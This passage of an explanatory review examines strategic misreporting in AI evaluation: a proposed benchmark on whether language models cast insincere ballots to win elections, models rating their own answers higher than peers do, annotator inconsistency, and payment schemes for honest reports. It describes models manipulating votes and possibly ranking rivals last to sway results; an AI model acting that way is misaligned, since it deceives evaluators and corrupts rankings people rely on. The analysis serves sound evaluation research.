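| Voter | Gains where a gain is possible | Submits a false ballot where none can help |
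|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Picks a valid ballot at random | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Tries every ballot and picks the best | 100% | 0% |

A model that succeeded in about a fifth of the promising elections would therefore be doing no better than chance. The random voter's success rate depends on the rule, and is 26.9% under plurality, where only the first place matters. A random ballot puts the right option first one time in three with three options, one in four with four, and one in five with five, which averages 26.1%. The actual rate is slightly higher because more than one choice helps in a few elections. Under Borda, where the lower places matter too, the random voter succeeds only 12.8% of the time.

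The paper reports no results for language models. It proposes testing four models with four prompts, for a total of 9,600 responses. The first prompt asks for an honest ballot, and the second stresses that honest voting is important. The third asks the model to get the best winner it can, and the fourth sets the same goal but tells the model it is an expert in voting theory.

#### What a high or low score would mean

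High scores under the last two prompts would show that models can find lies that get them a better result, as the small neural networks trained to manipulate elections could. The scores wouldn't show that models lie without encouragement, because each prompt either encourages honesty or asks for the best result. The benchmark has no neutral condition in which a model has preferences and is only asked to vote.

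Low scores could also be misleading, because the planned tests limit each response to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which leaves little room to compare ballots in writing. An AI agent that can write and run code could copy the benchmark's own method with a short program, so it might be able to manipulate a vote even if the model scored low under this limit.

The measured rate of misreporting also depends on how a study defines an honest approval ballot. The benchmark counts a ballot as honest only if the model approves the top half of the options, rounded up. A model that approves only its favourite out of four would count as misreporting, although the laboratory experiments described earlier would count the same ballot as honest.

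The model also knows every other ballot, which a rater of AI outputs rarely does. The nearest practical case is a group of AI agents that vote in turn on a shared plan or answer, where the last agent can read the earlier votes. Kube and Puppe's human subjects manipulated more successfully in that position, and the benchmark could show whether models do too.

### What happens when models rank one another?

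In some evaluations, the models being tested are the only raters. Each model answers the questions and ranks all the models' answers, and the combined rankings determine each model's place. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using anonymous answers in random order.

On three sets of questions written by GPT-4, the models ranked their own answers higher than the other five models did in 16 of 18 cases. The largest gap was in mathematics, where Claude 3 Opus ranked its own answers 4.0 on average and the other models ranked them 5.1. One exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked its own mathematics answers 0.7 places lower than the other models did.

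#### Consensus counting

The researchers combined the rankings using the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons. Including the models' rankings of themselves changed no model's average place by more than about 0.3.

Self-preference matters less here because every entrant is also a rater. When the rule compares answers A and B, the model that wrote A may vote for A, and the model that wrote B may vote for B. If both do, their votes cancel out and the four other models decide the comparison.

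The combined rankings were also closer to those of human voters on Arena. For the questions on general ability, the median correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.57 under the Kemeny rule, 0.51 under Borda, and 0.37 for the best single rater.

Instant runoff did far worse, with an average correlation of −0.15, even though every individual rater's average correlation was positive. This may be because of how the researchers turned a rule for choosing one winner into a full ranking, so the result is a poor reason to reject instant runoff for choosing a single winner.

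Gao and colleagues assume that each model's preferences are fixed and leave strategic behaviour to later research. The Kemeny rule can reduce the effect of a model's honest preference for its own work, but it isn't strategyproof. A model could still rank its closest rival last to help another model beat that rival.

#### Leaving out a model's ranking of itself

Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answer can change the result of a simple average. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol placed fourth when all eight raters' rankings counted. Based on the published figures, it would fall to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if self-rankings were left out.

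This correction doesn't prevent a model from favouring related models. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that automated raters prefer "student" models trained on data the rater generated, and that this bias is harder to detect than those identified in earlier research. An organiser may not know which models were trained on another model's output.

Excluding every model from the rater's company would cover some of these relationships, but it can discard many comparisons. It would have removed 31% to 63% of those in Han and Kim's data, depending on the rater. Neither exclusion removes the motive to push rivals down, because removing that motive requires an impartial rule.

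#### Mixed panels

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of raters from different companies. A panel reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but it may not outperform its best member. Han and Kim ranked nine models and counted how many of the 36 pairs each rater ordered differently from human voters.

| Rater | Pairs in a different order from human voters |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
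| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 |
| Majority of all five raters | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 |

The panel did better than three of its members and worse than the other two. An organiser who doesn't know which rater is best may still prefer a panel, since choosing one model at random risks a result like GPT-6 Luna's. Luna's poor result may be due to running with its reasoning switched off. Voters sometimes prefer the worse answer, so agreeing with them isn't the same as being accurate.

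Requiring two raters from different companies to agree gave mixed results. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the remaining one, so requiring them to agree caught no mistakes. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but left only eight pairs with a conclusion.

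Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Three of the raters, one from each company, all disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the answer pairs where none of the three declared a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could voter error, because each pair had only one human vote and three good raters would all disagree with a voter who chose the worse answer. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

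#### Keeping other opinions out of sight

Raters on a panel may stop being independent if they can see what others think. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models score identical answers with and without seeing six other people's responses to the question. Seeing those responses changed the scores, in opposite directions for different raters.

Such a change need not be strategic, because the rater's actual judgment may have changed. This is especially likely when a model can't tell whether an answer is right. When judging unaided, the raters gave high marks to known correct answers 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer. Where a trusted reference answer exists, an organiser can provide it and keep the other responses hidden, but the open-ended outputs that most need ranking usually have no such reference.

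## Paid annotators and payments for honest reports

Paid annotators usually judge each output once, for one purpose, so annotation records show more about how unstable people's judgments are than about whether anyone tried to influence the result.

### How stable are annotators' judgments?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Few preference datasets contain such repeats. The researchers used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators in the United States scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

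Some annotators gave very different scores to the same or similar text. One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

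The frequency of such changes is less clear. In the paper's main results, 20% of similar pairs in PRISM have scores at least 15 points apart, but the share is about 55% in an appendix that counts far more pairs. The figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but four of its seven pairs contain one prompt that is more harmful than the other, so some of those differences are correct.

#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

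Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority's verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random set.

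Removing the annotators with high ratios changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. A simulation in the appendix drew five annotators at a time. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

These changes don't prove that the original labels were wrong. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter. Majority votes of five also vary by chance, and the appendix gives no comparison figure for removing a random half. The measure can also penalise careful work. An annotator who scores a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 95 has good reason for the wide variation within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether removing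 inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model is an open question.

#### Telling inconsistency, disagreement and strategy apart

Filtering for consistency could help a strategic annotator. Someone who wants a model to refuse all questions about a topic can give every prompt on that topic a score of 100. That annotator looks perfectly consistent, so the filter keeps them and removes honest annotators who are less sure.

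Suppose an annotator ranks output B last when most others rank it second. That one ranking doesn't reveal the reason, but further observations could:

| Why B is last | The annotator ranks the same outputs again | The annotator ranks them when nothing depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, or no real opinion | B's place often changes | B's place often changes |
| Different taste, or a different reading of the instructions | B stays last | B stays last |
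| Strategy | B stays last if the incentive is the same | B moves up |

Repeating some questions adds little to the cost of a project. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats can identify annotators who answer almost at random, but they can't distinguish strategic misreporting from unusual preferences.

To estimate strategic misreporting, a developer would have to vary the stakes. It could tell a random half of its annotators that their rankings will train a model and the other half, truthfully, that theirs will not. It would also need to record who gave each ranking, what they knew about the counting rule, and whether they had an interest in the result. Ghafouri and colleagues' tests do not estimate strategic misreporting because they vary the timing, wording and order of questions but not the stakes.

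### People who know they are training an AI

Experiments with a bargaining game come closer to varying the stakes. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants received offers to split $10. Both sides got their shares if the participant accepted and nothing otherwise. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

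In the first experiment, with 217 people, those training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did. They expected to meet the AI in a later session, so they might have been hoping for better offers. The second experiment, with 339 people, therefore included a group whose AI would make offers only to others. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, and about as often as people training an AI for themselves.

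Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. The training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round, while the control group did not, so some of the difference may come from feeling watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments and found the same shift. Participants who had trained an AI kept behaving differently in a later session, even though they were told their choices would no longer train one. A purely strategic change should have disappeared along with the reason for it. The researchers concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

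A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested more directly whether people were calculating. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers they would make later. Accepting low offers would have paid them twice, once immediately and again when they made low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following a sense of fairness more than a plan to earn money.

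These experiments show that people can give different data when they know it will be used to train a model. They don't show that annotators would lie about which of several answers is better, because accepting an offer is a choice about money rather than a judgment of quality. An annotator who knows that a model will learn from a ranking may rank the answers by what they think the model ought to do instead of by which answer they would like to receive. Some developers would want that, but they should ask for it explicitly.

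#### Is there direct evidence of steering?

There appears to be no published case of paid annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that annotators are strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but it bases this claim on the theory of Borda-like reward models, not on observed behaviour.

The nearest real case involved members of the public rather than paid annotators. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, and users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay shows that people will steer a model when they can see the effect almost at once. A contractor who ranks outputs for training months before a model's release gets much less feedback and has more to lose if caught.

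### Paying for honest reports

A developer can use money or influence to make honesty worthwhile without knowing how common lying is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. These problems need different remedies, because a bonus large enough to make a bored annotator read carefully may have little effect on one who badly wants a particular result.

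| Scheme | Problem it addresses | What raters report | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check questions | Low effort | Anything with a known answer, including part of a ranking | Long used to check attention, but not shown to stop strategy |
| Payment for agreement | False answers from raters who care only about pay | One comparison each | Calculations on existing rankings |
| Adaptive weights | Exaggeration by raters who want influence | Probabilities for pairs | None |
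| Charges for influence | A wish to change the result | A value for every output | None |

#### Check questions with known answers

A developer can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay annotators a bonus for answering them correctly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies this approach for annotators who check an AI's work. In its simplest model, an annotator chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of e²/2. More effort makes a correct answer proportionally more likely.

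Suppose that effort e costs the annotator e²/2 dollars and is also the chance of a correct answer, 10% of questions are checks, and the bonus is $5. The annotator expects to gain 0.5e − e²/2 per question, which is highest at e = 0.5. Doubling either the share of checks or the bonus raises the best choice to full effort. With no checks, the best choice is no effort. In simulations where annotators responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the model assumed, effort fell in proportion but didn't reach zero.

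The scheme assumes that annotators can't recognise the checks and that the known answers are right. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee stable judgments elsewhere, since Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency even among annotators who had passed attention checks. A strategic annotator can also answer the obvious questions honestly and lie about the close ones, which have no known answer.

Check questions work a little better against burying when raters give full rankings. In the earlier Borda example, rater 1 made A win by reporting A, D, C, B, which put the weak output D above B. If the developer had planted D as a bad answer, that ranking would fail the check. Rater 1 could still pass by reporting A, C, B, D. This lie is less effective because it produces only a three-way tie between A, B and C, but honesty is still not rater 1's best choice.

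Public websites can rarely use this method. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers check questions and contracts infeasible for anonymous users, and instead uses known differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's choices.

#### Payment for agreement with other raters

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can pay raters according to how their answers fit with other people's. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for comparisons that uses three raters. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A.

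Rater 1's payment depends on where the other two answers place C. If C loses to A but beats B, the answers imply that A is better than B. If C beats A but loses to B, they imply the opposite. Rater 1 earns $2 for agreeing with the implied order and loses $2 for contradicting it. If C beats both or loses to both, the answers imply no order between A and B, and rater 1 gets nothing.

If A, B and C have the strengths 3, 2 and 1 used earlier to explain the Bradley–Terry model, C falls between A and B in the order A, C, B with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and in the order B, C, A with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. Choosing A therefore earns rater 1 about 17 cents on average, and choosing B loses about 17 cents. A developer could add a flat $2 so that nobody owes money.

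In Chen and colleagues' model, rater 1 doesn't know these strengths. All raters are similar in advance, so rater 1's own preference is the best available clue to what the others will say. Under these assumptions, a rater does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. Honest answers from everyone also pay at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. The average payment is zero if everyone answers at random, but raters earn as much when they all reverse their answers as when they are all honest.

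The incentive can fail when raters know that their tastes differ. A rater who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A earns more by reporting A. Chen and colleagues warn that the scheme may fail on polarised subjects such as politics, where a developer may most want to hear from minorities.

The model also leaves out effort and any wish to distort the ranking. In the example, a rater loses about 33 cents on average by reporting B instead of A, so one who would gain a dollar from pushing A down would still lie. The developer could raise the payments, but it would have to know how much the result matters to each rater.

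To test the scheme, Chen and colleagues calculated what it would have paid 249 people who had already ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose a group with fairly similar tastes to fit their assumptions. More than 75% would have received a positive average payment for their actual rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The test did not compare actual rankings with strategic misreporting, and the people in the dataset were not responding to these payments. The data came from full rankings, but the scheme's guarantee covers raters who each report one comparison.

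#### Weights that adapt to a rater's record

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider raters who repeatedly report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer combines their reports in a weighted average, trains the model, and later learns from customers which answer they preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

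new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The number α controls how quickly a poor record reduces a rater's weight.

Suppose a rater believes A has an 80% chance of being preferred. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 gives 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If every round is like this one, an honest rater ends with an expected weight about 1.6 times that of a rater who always exaggerates.

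Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a rater's expected total weight. They also prove that the combined forecast's average disadvantage against the best single rater shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Neither a simple average nor the median achieves this. Raters in their model want their own report to be selected, so under a median rule they all converge on the same number, whatever they believe. The earlier results in favour of medians are consistent with this because they concern raters who want the outcome to be close to their own ideal.

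The proof assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who cares about one comparison may give up future weight to influence it, and in the last round there is no future weight to lose. The method also treats a rater's preference as a forecast of what customers will choose. A rater with unusual tastes must either predict the majority's choice or lose influence, so the method is better suited to questions of accuracy than of value.

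Hao and Duan tested the method on a summarisation task using randomly generated preferences and outcomes, not people. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* uses a similar model in which raters may want payment as well as influence. Both papers deal with pairs of outputs, so a developer who collects full rankings would need a new way to score them.

#### Charges for changing a shared model

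Charging participants is the most direct way to address misreporting meant to change the result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as departments of a company, that share the cost of training one model. Each group submits its size and a reward model that describes its preferences. The developer trains the model to maximize its total value to all groups, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

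Each group then pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. The developer works out how well the others would have done if it had trained the model without that group, and subtracts how well they do with the model it actually trained. A small example, which ignores the penalty, has two groups and two possible models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's true value | $6 | $5 |
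| Group 2's true value | $1 | $4 |
| **Total with honest reports** | **$7** | **$9** |
| Group 1's false report | $6 | $0 |
| **Total with group 1's false report** | **$7** | **$4** |

With honest reports, Y wins. Group 2 would have chosen Y anyway, so group 1 pays nothing and keeps the full $5 that Y is worth to it. If group 1 pretends that Y is worthless, X wins and group 2's value falls from $4 to $1. Group 1 must then pay the $3 difference. X is worth $6 to group 1, so it is left with $3, which is $2 less than it gets by reporting honestly.

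Honest groups sometimes pay too, as group 2 does here. Without group 2, group 1 would have had X, worth $6 to it, instead of Y, worth $5. Group 2 therefore pays the $1 difference, but it still comes out $3 ahead.

Sun and colleagues prove that under their payment scheme, no group can gain by misreporting its preferences or its size, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because every group wants to pay less and can put a monetary value on the model. The scheme also takes the strength of preferences into account, unlike the Pessimistic Median method, which needs no payments. But a group's willingness to pay may reflect its wealth as much as its need.

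Unlike a full ranking, a reward model shows how much better one output is than another, which is needed to calculate the charges. If the developer's version of each reward model is slightly wrong, a group may gain from lying, but the gain is limited. For a group of ten, with errors of at most 0.01 in any output's value, the total gain can't exceed 0.2 on a scale where each member's favourite output is worth at most 1.

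To calculate the charges exactly, the developer must do one extra training run per group, leaving that group out. Treating each of InstructGPT's contractors as a group would require about 40 extra runs. The developer could avoid the extra training by using versions of the model saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee. Shorter extra runs preserve the guarantee, but the developer may have to pay some groups.

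Sun and colleagues tried the charges with the language model Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but the charge outweighed the benefit in every case. The researchers tested only these two kinds of lie and chose among a limited set of blended models.

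Paid annotators expect to receive money, so a developer could pay them a flat fee and subtract the charge from it. This leaves the incentive unchanged as long as the fee doesn't depend on a person's own report. The developer would still have to ask annotators how much each possible model is worth to them in dollars, which few could answer reliably. The guarantee also covers only one group misreporting at a time, so groups that coordinate their reports might still gain.
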